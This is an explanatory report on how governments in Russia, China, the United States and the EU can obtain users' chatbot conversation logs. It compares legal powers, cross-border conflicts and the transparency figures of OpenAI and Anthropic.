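OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in Russia, although some Russians reach them through a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Foreign companies that serve Russians must follow Russia's rule on keeping citizens' personal data in Russian databases. B1's *Law Messenger* explains that parliament reworded the rule from 1 July 2025. The rule used to require companies to use databases in Russia when collecting the data, and now forbids them to use databases abroad when collecting it. Storing Russians'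 names and chatbot conversations only in California or China would be hard to reconcile with either version.

In late October 2026, Roskomnadzor added Google, Apple and Microsoft to the register of organisers of information dissemination, according to *Microsoft и Apple включены в реестр организаторов распространения информации* (2026) in Парламентская газета, the Russian parliament's newspaper. Google and Microsoft both run chatbots, but it is unclear whether the entries cover these or only services such as email. Registration gives the government grounds to punish a company that refuses to comply, though it doesn't connect the FSB to servers in the United States. The same newspaper warned in *Иностранных IT-гигантов обязали обезопасить данные и переписку россиян* (2026) that all three companies could be blocked.

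Telegram, a messaging app that millions of Russians use, is an example of that pressure. A Moscow court ordered internet companies to block it in 2018 after it refused to help the FSB decrypt messages. The authorities later let it operate openly, but by February 2026 they were restricting it again. CPJ, a press freedom group, quotes Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, as saying that the state wanted to push people onto Max, an app "built for surveillance and political censorship". Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov replied that "there is a law, and it must be followed". If the authorities restricted foreign chatbots in the same way, more Russians would turn to Alice and GigaChat, whose owners the FSB can take to court in Moscow.

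### The government's case and the two European rulings

The Russian government justifies these powers mainly as a way to fight terrorism, and more recently as a way to fight fraud and protect Russians' data. In *Podchasov* it cited a deadly attack in St Petersburg in April 2017 and another that the authorities prevented that December. It said that people abroad had coordinated both through Telegram's "secret chats", which only the sender and recipient can read. It also argued that officers always needed a court's permission and that keys would decrypt only the conversations the court had approved.

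The case began in July 2017, when the FSB told Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six people suspected of terrorism-related activity. Telegram replied that it could not do this without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, challenged the demand with 34 others and lost in every Russian court that heard the case.

The European Court of Human Rights accepted that fighting terrorism and crime was a legitimate aim. But it found that the law violated the right to private life by requiring companies to store everyone's messages, whether or not they were suspected of anything, by giving the security services direct access without adequate safeguards, and by making it possible to force a company to weaken encryption for all its users. The government's examples are a poor argument for storing ordinary messages, because the plotters had used chats that Telegram could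 not read.

The encryption finding matters less for ordinary chatbots, whose providers can already read what users type, than it would for a service like Proton's Lumo, which stores histories that only the user can unlock. The findings on storage and direct access also apply to Alice and GigaChat if the companies behind them have the same duties as Telegram.

In *Zakharov*, eight years earlier, the judges had found fault with almost every stage of phone interception. The law did not clearly define who could become a target, and it let agencies keep irrelevant material for six months. The prosecutors who supervised the system were not independent enough, and their reports were secret. People who suspected surveillance could complain only if they could prove it, and the Russian courts had dismissed the editor's claim for lack of proof. The judges called the requirement for court approval an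 important safeguard, but the direct connection let officers bypass it.

Neither ruling has changed the system. Ten days after *Zakharov*, President Putin signed a law that allowed Russia's Constitutional Court to declare such judgments unenforceable. In *Podchasov*, the government confirmed that the rules the European court had condemned in 2015 also governed access to stored internet messages. The Council of Europe, to which that court belongs, expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia then passed a law against carrying out any judgment that took effect after 15 March that year. International law still requires Russia to comply with rulings about events before 16 September 2022. But the European court cannot hear complaints about anything Russia has done since that date, so someone whose conversation with Alice the FSB copies today cannot bring a case there.

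## What can Chinese authorities obtain?

Chinese police and state security officers can demand a user's conversations from the company that stores them without a judge's approval. Published laws set out these powers, but there is little public evidence of how the agencies use them on chatbots. The best-documented example is a criminal case in Shanghai, in which a court relied on customers' chats to convict the makers of a companion app. China has not published technical rules like those for SORM, so outsiders can only infer whether its agencies also have their own connections to chatbot companies.

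### What the statutes require

Suppose the nurse works in Chengdu and asks Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, about the memo. She would have reason to be careful, because in January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, for warning colleagues on the messaging app WeChat about a SARS-like illness. If officers wanted her log, ByteDance would have duties under several laws.

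| Law now in force | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, amended from 1 January 2026 | Keep network logs for at least six months (Article 23); check real identities for certain services (Article 26); give police and state security technical support (Article 30) |
| Data Security Law, 2021 | Cooperate when police or state security collect data to protect national security or investigate crime (Article 35) |
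| National Intelligence Law, 2017, revised 2018 | Support intelligence work (Article 7) and give agencies necessary help when they call for it (Article 14) |
| Counter-Espionage Law, revised 2023 | Let state security officers consult and take relevant data (Article 26); supply evidence of espionage truthfully, without refusing (Article 32) |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Protect prompts (Article 11); report users who break the law (Article 14); cooperate with inspections (Article 19) |

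The six-month rule covers records of "network operational status and cybersecurity incidents", in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). These would include connection times and IP addresses but do not clearly include prompts. Russia's storage rule, by contrast, expressly covers the content of messages. If the nurse deleted her chat, the Chinese rule might only require ByteDance to keep a record that she had connected.

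The identity rule covers internet access, telephone accounts, messaging and the publication of information. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't clearly fall into any of these categories, but separate rules on AI-generated content also require identity checks. Many people also sign in to Chinese apps with a mobile number, and the phone company must know who owns it. The police could therefore probably identify the nurse with one more request.

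The Cybersecurity Law doesn't define "technical support and assistance". The Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 is more specific. It requires internet companies to provide technical interfaces and decryption for terrorism investigations, and is the closest published Chinese rule to Russia's SORM. There appears to be no public evidence that a chatbot company has built such an interface.

### Who approves a demand

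Under police rules from 2019, the head of the police unit investigating an ordinary criminal case approves requests for stored electronic data. The unit then sends the company a notice describing the data it wants.

The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires state security officers to get approval from the head of a state security office at city level or above before they collect data. At least two officers must carry out the collection and show their identification. They may take no more than their assignment requires and may use it only for counter-espionage. With the same level of approval, they can inspect a company's or a person's electronic equipment.

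The Counter-Espionage Law requires "strict approval formalities" for covert technical surveillance but doesn't name the official who must approve it. The Data Security Law is similarly vague about collecting stored data. In criminal investigations, the Criminal Procedure Law limits police use of technical surveillance mainly to serious crimes. Each approval lasts three months and can be extended.

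The executive branch grants all these approvals. A Chinese officer needs only a superior's consent to read the nurse's prompts, while an American agent would need a judge's warrant.

The counter-espionage powers could apply to the nurse if she sent the memo to a foreign newspaper. The law's definition of espionage includes illegally providing an overseas organisation with documents or data "related to national security or interests", even if they are not state secrets. An official could argue that a memo about a hidden outbreak meets that description. If she sent it to a local newspaper instead, the police would probably have to investigate some other offence.

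Neither the Data Security Law nor the Counter-Espionage Law requires a demand to name a user, so it seems officers could demand a reverse prompt search from ByteDance. This is an inference from the laws' wording, since no Chinese example appears to be public.

### A duty to report users

The 2023 generative AI measures apply to companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public in China. Article 11 forbids these companies from illegally keeping prompts and usage records that can identify a user, or illegally giving them to others. Because it forbids only illegal disclosure, a company can still comply with a lawful police demand.

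Article 19 requires companies to cooperate with inspections by the authorities. They must explain their training data and algorithms, and provide "necessary" technical and data support. These inspections are meant to check the service, but the wording does not clearly exclude users' conversations. Inspectors must keep any personal information they see confidential.

Article 14 matters more for the nurse. If a provider discovers that someone is using its chatbot for illegal activities, it must act against the user, for example by warning them or suspending the account. It must also keep the relevant records and report the matter to the authorities. Unlike OpenAI's test for reporting violence, this duty doesn't depend on how serious or imminent the harm is, so it could cover a minor offence.

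Providers automatically look for forbidden prompts. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee told them to use keyword lists or classifiers to check what users type, and to take measures such as suspending service after three illegal or harmful inputs in a row, or five in a day. Asking whether to contact a journalist is not in itself a crime, but a provider unsure whether the memo was secret could be punished for not reporting the nurse. It would therefore have good reason to report her, and she might never learn that it had.

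### Companion chatbots

China has separate rules for chatbots that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025, and the final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. They would apply if the nurse confided in a virtual boyfriend, but they exclude customer service, work assistants and ordinary question-and-answer services, such as asking Doubao about whistleblowing.

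Under the Cyberspace Administration's draft, a provider that found that a user posed or faced a major safety risk would have had to restrict the service, save the records and report to the authorities. A human employee would also have had to take over the conversation if a user announced a plan for suicide or self-harm. The final version omits both requirements. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, Article 24 now concerns major risks in the service itself, and requires the provider to act and keep records but not to report to the authorities.

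Article 13 requires a provider to intervene when a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or is losing a large amount of money. The provider must promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, whose details it may have collected at registration. An adult's emergency contact might be a spouse or parent, and possibly the same person the user has complained about to the chatbot.

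Companion apps must still report illegal activity under the 2023 measures, although the broader duty to report people merely because they seemed to be a safety risk has been removed. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the new measures supplement the older rules and do not replace them.

Article 16 lets users copy and delete their chat history and forbids providers to give conversations to third parties without consent, "except as otherwise provided by law". That exception preserves the powers of the police and state security. Article 29 requires providers to cooperate with official inspections. Fines under the measures reach 200,000 yuan (about $29,000) if a violation harms someone's life or health.

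Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and ByteDance disabled persona features in their chatbots, according to Caixin Global (2026). Some users then tried to bring back their virtual partners by uploading the old conversations to other apps, Fortune (2026) reports. Anyone who succeeded may have given a second company a copy of the log.

### What the National Intelligence Law compels

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law", a phrase that people quoting the article often leave out. Foreign politicians often cite the law as proof that every Chinese company must spy for the state.

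Under the broad reading, this article lets intelligence officers demand almost anything from anyone. In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017) called the new duties "ill-defined and open-ended" and saw a shift from defence to offence. A bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC 2023) similarly warned that China's security laws as a group gave Beijing more legal grounds to obtain data held by American companies in China, and might compel those companies' Chinese employees to assist its intelligence work.

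The text is narrower than that reading suggests. Article 7 states a general duty and does not describe how an agency would demand a file. Article 14 comes closer to describing such a demand, but it covers only "necessary" help with intelligence work that the agency is conducting lawfully. The Chinese verb for what the agency may do can mean either "ask" or "require", and Du and Yu (2020) use "require" in their summary. Article 11 focuses the agencies' work on harmful acts by foreigners, or by Chinese people working with or for them. As written, the law would not cover a purely domestic dispute between the nurse and her hospital, but a foreign official's use of DeepSeek would be much closer to its purpose.

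Some specialists think the law's wording matters less than the Communist Party's power. In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief from Sweden's National China Centre, Carlsson (2025) argues that the law confirmed an existing practice. She writes that companies and individuals find it hard to refuse because the legal system is part of the party-state, and that this difficulty comes from power relations and custom rather than any statute. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, has likewise argued that the law is narrower than its reputation and that the debate over it misses the real source of state power. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* (Government of Canada), published by Canada's intelligence service, also says the law codified existing practice, but finds that it added significant new principles.

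Users are not necessarily safe even if Chinese law is read narrowly. In 2018 lawyers engaged by Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, argued that Chinese law did not oblige it to put secret access points into its products. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that a close reading of the statutes could not settle the matter, because the government faced no effective legal limits if it wanted the company's help. *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023), a report by the USCC, a commission of the US Congress, reached a similar conclusion about the whole legal system, finding that the Party uses law "to wield power, not constrain it".

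The narrower reading of Article 7 fits the text better, and officers who wanted a chat log would have a clearer legal basis in the Data Security Law or the Counter-Espionage Law. Evidence also supports the argument about Party control. In 2021 a state-backed company took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its directors. In 2015 the police announced that they would set up offices inside major internet companies. This does not prove that officials read Doubao conversations, but it makes a prolonged public refusal by ByteDance unlikely, and repealing Article 7 would probably change little.

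### Refusing or challenging a demand

A company that refuses to supply data under the Data Security Law can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000), and the managers responsible up to 100,000 yuan. The Counter-Espionage Law refers to the same penalties. CSET's translation of the amended Cybersecurity Law lists no specific fine for withholding technical support.

The statutory fines are small for a company of ByteDance's size, but the authorities have stronger means of pressure. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws. The case shows how much a technology company risks by coming into conflict with its regulator, though it did not concern a refusal to help the police.

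A provider could turn away a state security officer who arrived alone, or object that a demand went beyond the officers' assignment. If the authorities fined it, it could ask for an administrative review and then sue. No Chinese chatbot company appears to have publicly contested a demand for a user's log, whereas Yandex went to court over its dispute with the FSB.

The nurse would have less chance to object. China's Personal Information Protection Law generally requires state bodies to notify people whose data they process, unless secrecy rules apply or notice would obstruct official work. Chinese courts do not hear administrative lawsuits over steps the police take under the Criminal Procedure Law. She could complain to prosecutors about some kinds of misconduct, if she knew about them.

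If prosecutors used the log at her trial, her lawyer could challenge it as evidence. The 2016 rules on electronic evidence mainly address whether data is genuine and complete, and investigators can often remedy a procedural flaw by correcting it or giving a reasonable explanation. China's constitution protects the privacy of correspondence but lets the police and prosecutors inspect correspondence for state security or criminal investigations. Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute for violating the constitution.

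### The Alien Chat case

The Shanghai case concerned Alien Chat, an "emotional companionship" app that two developers launched in 2023. It ran on an overseas AI model, according to China Daily. Police detained the developers in April 2024 after explicit content was found in the app's chat histories. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that the app had 116,000 registered users by then, 24,000 of whom had paid.

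The trial court found "obscene material" in 3,618 (about 29%) of 12,495 randomly sampled chats from 150 paying users. In September 2025 it sentenced the developers to four years and 18 months in prison, respectively, for producing pornographic material for profit. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that an appeal court adjourned the case in January 2026 to wait for expert opinions on technical questions. The appeal was still open in mid-April, according to *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026).

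The logs served as evidence against the company, not its users. Someone working on the case still had to examine about 83 intimate chats per sampled user. None of the reports describes those users as suspects or mentions anyone asking for their consent. The reports also do not explain how the police first obtained the histories. The police may have seized the company's servers instead of sending it a formal demand.

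The case also gives other companies a reason to read their users' chats. If a court can imprison developers for what their model writes in private conversations, providers will want to find such material before the police do. Monitoring chats for it would also show providers a great deal about their users.

There appears to be no well-documented case in which Chinese police obtained a person's log from a chatbot company and it was used to convict them. In 2023 police in Gansu province detained a man who had used ChatGPT to write false reports of a train crash, but they found him through the articles he had published and then searched his computer. A case that relied on logs from a Chinese provider could easily go unreported, because China doesn't publish all its court judgments and closes trials involving state secrets to the public.

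### What the providers promise

DeepSeek's English-language privacy policy from early 2025 allowed it to share users' information with police and public authorities if it believed in good faith that this was necessary to comply with the law or a government request. Many American policies have similar wording, but DeepSeek stores the data in China, so the requests would be made under Chinese law. Regulators in several countries have acted against the company, partly for that reason.

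The privacy policies of Chinese apps for the domestic market, such as Doubao and Qwen, commonly include an exception based on a national standard for personal information. The exception lets the company share data without consent when this directly concerns national security or a criminal investigation. Even a policy without that clause could not override Article 35 of the Data Security Law.

DeepSeek has stored conversations in a form it could hand over. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found an unprotected DeepSeek database on the internet that contained users' chat histories in plain text. It is not publicly known whether DeepSeek has given any users' conversations to Chinese agencies, or how many.

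## What happens when a demand crosses a border?

DeepSeek stores its users' conversations in China, but many of them live elsewhere and have rights under their own country's law. A ChatGPT user in France has a contract with OpenAI's Irish company, which belongs to an American group that keeps data in the United States and other countries. France can claim authority because the user lives there, Ireland because the contracting company is there, and the United States because it has power over the parent company and any servers in the country.

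Police can search a building only in their own country, so their access to evidence traditionally depended on where it was. That works badly for chat logs, because a provider can copy them to another continent in seconds. Under American law, access now depends mainly on whether a company under US jurisdiction controls the data. Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, it depends on whether the company offers its service in the EU. Russia requires companies to store certain data in Russia, and China restricts what they can give to foreign police. One country's law can therefore require a provider to obey a demand that another country's law forbids it to obey.

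### The CLOUD Act

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to produce them, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that a warrant under the SCA did not reach data abroad. The government took the case to the Supreme Court, but Congress settled the question first by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018.

The CLOUD Act requires a provider under US jurisdiction to disclose data in its possession, custody or control even if it stores the data abroad, according to EconoTimes' *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026). The Act does not lower the standard for getting the data, so American police who need a warrant for prompts stored in Texas also need one for prompts stored in Dublin.

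Storing chats in Europe gives little protection if an American company can retrieve them. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (Balsillie Papers, 2026) cites Microsoft's June 2025 testimony to the French Senate as proof that American providers cannot guarantee that foreign data will stay out of reach of US legal process.

The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a judge to cancel or narrow a demand for a foreigner's data if disclosure could break the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The judge weighs both countries' interests, the provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the evidence and whether investigators could get it another way. But a government qualifies only if it has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, and neither France nor Ireland has one. OpenAI could still ask the court to consider European law under older case law, but it would probably struggle. In 1987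 the Supreme Court said a French law against giving evidence to foreign courts did not stop an American court from ordering a company to produce evidence.

### Requests to American companies

The SCA generally bars American providers from giving the content of communications directly to a foreign government, even in an emergency. A foreign investigator who wants a chatbot conversation log usually has to use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to gather evidence for it. The US Justice Department reviews the request and, if it agrees to help, obtains a warrant from an American judge. The investigator must therefore supply enough evidence to meet the American standard of probable cause.

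The rule is looser for non-content data, which the SCA lets providers give to foreign authorities voluntarily. OpenAI says its American company may answer a foreign order directly if the order is valid in the country that issued it and disclosure is consistent with US law and international human rights norms.

A CLOUD Act agreement lifts the ban on disclosing content, so police in the partner country can send their own orders straight to American companies, as long as the orders do not target Americans. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that only two such agreements exist, with the United Kingdom, in force since 2022, and with Australia, in force since 2024. Canada began formal talks in 2022 but has not reached an agreement.

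The Justice Department told Congress in November 2024 that Britain had sent American companies more than 20,000 requests in about two years under its agreement with the United States, almost all of them for live interception, while the United States had sent 63 to British companies. The imbalance reflects where the large providers are, and may help explain why other governments want an agreement more than the United States does.

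The EU and the United States have been negotiating an agreement on electronic evidence since 2019, because both accept that their existing treaty is too slow. *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), by DFRLab, a research unit of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, reports that the talks were well advanced before the US administration changed in 2025 but have since frozen. A joint meeting of justice ministers planned for late June 2026 disappeared from the public calendar without explanation. This account relies partly on unnamed workshop participants, and Microsoft, which would benefit from an agreement, supported the work. But the paper also cites separate research from June that found the talks had stalled.

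On 23 November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act against foreign critics, according to a memo that Reuters saw. He wrote that the Act "should not be conflated with China's data access rules". He has a point, since American police, unlike Chinese police, need a judge's approval to read a chat. But a European government that wants to control who can read its citizens' conversations has reason to object to both.

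The American ban may not apply to chatbots. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, Judge Corley left open whether the SCA covers them. If courts decided that it does not, American providers could give chats directly to foreign police without breaking the Act. European data-protection law would still apply to European users, but users in countries with weak privacy laws could lose an important protection.

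### Article 48 of the GDPR

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order or official decision demanding personal data can be enforced in the EU only under an international agreement, such as a mutual assistance treaty. Companies can still rely on the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains how companies should respond to foreign demands for data in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025). The guidelines require a company to have both a legal basis for disclosing the data and a permitted ground for sending it outside the EU. A foreign demand does not by itself provide either. If a treaty covers only cooperation between governments, the company should generally refer the foreign investigator to its own national authorities.

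If the FBI sent a warrant to OpenAI's Irish company, the user's consent would usually be an unsuitable legal basis for disclosure, and the company could rely on its own "legitimate interests" only in exceptional cases. The European Data Protection Board has found, in one situation, that users' rights outweighed a company's wish to avoid foreign penalties. OpenAI Ireland would therefore be safest telling the FBI to ask the Irish government.

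The FBI can avoid much of this by sending the warrant to OpenAI in the United States. The Board says Article 48 does not apply when a foreign authority makes its demand to a parent company in its own country, even if the parent then has to get the data from a European subsidiary. The subsidiary still needs a lawful basis for the transfer, but the Board adds that the ground for sending the data may be an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that another country protects personal data well enough. The barrier is therefore weakest against the United States, where most of the large chatbot companies have their headquarters.

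### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

The Commission adopted its current adequacy decision for the United States in 2023. It covers American companies that join the Data Privacy Framework, and more than 3,700 had joined by November 2026. The Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, partly because of American surveillance. The 2023 decision relies on President Biden's surveillance order and on the Data Protection Review Court. *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) reports that the review court had received only two complaints by May 2026.

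Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without sufficient safeguards. The General Court rejected his case on 3 September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October. The appeal was still pending in late November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

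The judges may reject the appeal without deciding whether American protection is good enough. Theodore Christakis, a law professor quoted by the Cross-Border Data Forum, expects them to find that Latombe had no right to sue, because the decision affects him no differently from millions of other users.

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The agency's independence matters because it enforces the promises that American companies make under the framework. The framework remains in force, so the privacy group noyb was premature in announcing that the ruling "just blew up" data transfers. In July the European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission to review its decision. European Commission official Louisa Klingvall said in November that the ruling mainly concerned the framework's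 commercial side and not government access, according to Duball.

The trade commission does not supervise spies, so that answer is reasonable, but the bodies that do supervise them are also vulnerable. Scott points out that the president can remove the review court's judges. Trump has also fired without cause two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US surveillance watchdog, and the dispute has reached an appeals court (James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose cases ended both earlier arrangements, was preparing a new challenge in August.

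If the framework ended, companies could still send data to America under standard contracts approved by the Commission. But a court ruling that American surveillance is excessive would also threaten those contracts, because a contract between two companies does not bind the NSA.

### China's blocking rules

China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without approval from the Chinese authorities. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal information. These rules cover all kinds of data, whereas the American ban covers only content. A company that breaks the Data Security Law's rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $740,000) in serious cases, and can lose its licence.

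A foreign judge may not accept Chinese law as a reason to withhold records. In 2019 an American appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records in an investigation into North Korea. The banks argued that Chinese law required investigators to use the mutual assistance treaty. The court could pressure them because they did business through the American financial system. A chatbot company with no staff or assets in the United States would have less to fear from such fines.

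### European action against DeepSeek

DeepSeek had no headquarters in the EU when its app became popular in January 2025, so no single national regulator took the lead.

Italy's privacy regulator acted first, asking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what data it collected and where it stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, although people who had installed it could reportedly keep using it.

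On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to stop transferring user data to China, make the transfers lawful or withdraw its app from the German market. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove it, and neither appears to have announced that it would.

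Regulators in France, Ireland, Belgium and the Netherlands also began asking questions about DeepSeek in early 2025, and the Dutch regulator warned people about typing personal information into the chatbot. None of them appears to have published a fine against DeepSeek over data transfers to China.

The Irish regulator had more power over TikTok, which has its European headquarters in Dublin. In May 2025 it fined the company €530 million, mostly because staff in China could remotely access European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there. TikTok appealed. In both cases the regulators relied on what Chinese law allows and did not show that Chinese officials had read anyone's messages.

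### A ChatGPT user in Lyon

Suppose a purchasing manager in Lyon asks ChatGPT how to disguise bribes he has taken from suppliers in Chicago, Moscow and Chengdu. Investigators in all four countries learn of the payments and want his chats.

The French judge has the strongest claim, since the suspect and the crime are both in France. She could send a European Production Order to OpenAI in Dublin, because this kind of bribery carries up to five years in prison. But France may not have passed its own e-Evidence law yet. In that case, she may still need the older route through the Irish government, because Ireland does not take part in the European Investigation Order, the system most EU countries use to gather evidence for each other.

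A production order could also conflict with American law if OpenAI's American company holds the chats. OpenAI could object within ten days, but not merely because the data is in the United States. If the judge still wanted to uphold the order, a French court would have to review the conflict and weigh each country's connection to the case, among other factors. DFRLab notes that no case law yet shows how courts will weigh these factors. If OpenAI won, the judge would have to ask the US Justice Department for help. It might be better for her to have police seize the manager's phone, since that needs no help from abroad.

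If the FBI had probable cause to believe the chats contained evidence of an American crime, such as wire fraud, it could get a warrant and serve it on OpenAI in the United States without permission from France or Ireland. American intelligence agencies could not use Section 702 for an ordinary bribery case.

The Russian investigator could not use SORM, because OpenAI is not connected to it. He could ask Ireland or the United States for mutual assistance, but either might refuse, especially if the case looked political. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so a threat to block it would put little pressure on the company. He could more easily question the Moscow supplier and search his phone for messages from Lyon.

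Police in Chengdu would face a similar difficulty. China has mutual assistance treaties with France and the United States, but a request would have to go through national authorities. OpenAI also has no service in China that the police could threaten. The police could search the local supplier's devices or, if the manager visited Chengdu, his phone.

### The same user on DeepSeek

If the manager had used DeepSeek's app, the Chengdu police would have the easiest time getting his chats. With approval from the head of their own unit, they could ask DeepSeek for them, and neither the French authorities nor the manager would necessarily find out.

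The French judge could try issuing a production order, because the Regulation also covers foreign companies that offer qualifying services in the EU. Salgado and colleagues warn that judges may not know where to send an order if a provider has not designated an office or representative. Even if DeepSeek received the order, Chinese law would forbid it to comply without official approval. The judge would probably have to ask the Chinese government for the chats.

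The FBI could argue that DeepSeek is subject to US jurisdiction because Americans use it, but would struggle to enforce a warrant in China. A Russian investigator would also need Chinese approval, though China might be more willing to help Russia than to help the United States.

All of this depends on who runs the model. If the manager used a DeepSeek model on an American company's servers, the FBI could serve a warrant on that company. If he ran it offline on his laptop, investigators would need the laptop.

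### The four jurisdictions compared

The table covers the contents of stored chats in criminal investigations, except where it mentions intelligence work.

| | United States | European Union | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises access | A judge | A judge, for a cross-border order | A judge, but officers can connect without showing the order | The head of the police unit; a senior state security official in espionage cases |
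| Threshold | Probable cause | Necessary and proportionate; usually an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years | Usually an offence with a maximum sentence above three years, or a claimed security threat | Relevance to an investigation; stricter rules for covert surveillance |
| Storage duty | None in general; 90 days on request, renewable once | None in general; 60 days on request, plus 30 | Six months for messages on registered services; one source says three years | Six months for network logs; unclear for prompts |
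| Can the provider see and contest the demand? | Yes | Yes, but it sees only a certificate and has limited grounds | Not with direct access; it can fight the duty to connect | It sees a formal request; no chatbot company is known to have contested one |
| Notice to the user | From the provider, unless a judge forbids it | From the authorities, who can delay it | Not required for interception | Generally required, with broad exceptions for secrecy |
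| Remedy | Challenge the evidence under the Constitution; limited right to sue | Challenge the order in the country that issued it | Russian courts, usually with proof of surveillance; no European court for new cases | Complain to prosecutors or challenge the evidence at trial |
| Public reporting | Voluntary company reports; official figures for Section 702 | Yearly national statistics and a Commission report | Some company figures, which omit direct access | No known figures for chatbots |

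## How often do governments ask, and how do providers answer?

Governments asked OpenAI for the contents of users' conversations 146 times in the first half of 2026, up from eight in the first half of 2024. These figures come from the company's transparency reports, which periodically list the number of government demands and how the company responded. They are small for a service with about a billion users, but they cover only formal requests.

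### OpenAI's figures

| Half-year | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 (18) | 8 (6) | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The numbers in brackets show how many requests led OpenAI to disclose data. OpenAI gives only the totals on its summary page for 2026. The table has no row for the first half of 2025.

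OpenAI received 37 requests of all kinds in the first half of 2024 and 794 in the first half of 2026, more than 21 times as many. At first, requests grew only about as fast as the number of users. OpenAI received 71 requests in the second half of 2024 and 309 in the second half of 2025, 4.4 times as many. Shibu (2025) reports in *OpenAI Made More Money in the First Six Months of the Year* that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, four times as many as a year earlier.

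Requests then began to grow faster than the number of users. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), and just over 900 million in February 2026. Requests therefore rose from about 39 per 100 million weekly users in late 2025 to about 88 in early 2026. Police may have learned that OpenAI keeps useful records, since the first known warrant for ChatGPT data became public in October 2025.

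Some requests probably also follow from the providers' own reports of child abuse material. Anthropic asks officers on its *Law Enforcement Requests* page to include the NCMEC report number, if there is one. OpenAI sends NCMEC so many reports that police follow-ups on even a small fraction could account for many of the 794 requests.

In more than three-quarters of the requests in early 2026, police asked for non-content data, such as who held an account or when it connected, rather than what the user had typed.

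In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests, 65% of non-content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. These percentages don't measure how strongly the company resists requests, because OpenAI doesn't explain why it disclosed nothing in the other cases. It may have rejected some requests and found no matching account for others, or users may have already deleted the data. A request also counts as answered if OpenAI supplied only part of what the police wanted. Ten emergency requests are too few to show a pattern.

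### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic receives far fewer requests. Anthropic counted one in the second half of 2024, for non-content data, and disclosed nothing. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic received none at all. Its figures for the second half of 2025 were the first to show regular demand:

| Type of request | Requests | Accounts | Requests that produced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2 | 8 | 2 |
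| Non-content | 20 | 55 | 7 |
| Emergency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preservation | 7 | 29 | Not applicable |

As of its last update on 23 July, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) did not yet cover government requests from the first half of 2026.

OpenAI counts the accounts whose data it disclosed, while Anthropic appears to count every account named in a request. Anthropic's 55 accounts therefore can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 307 for non-content data.

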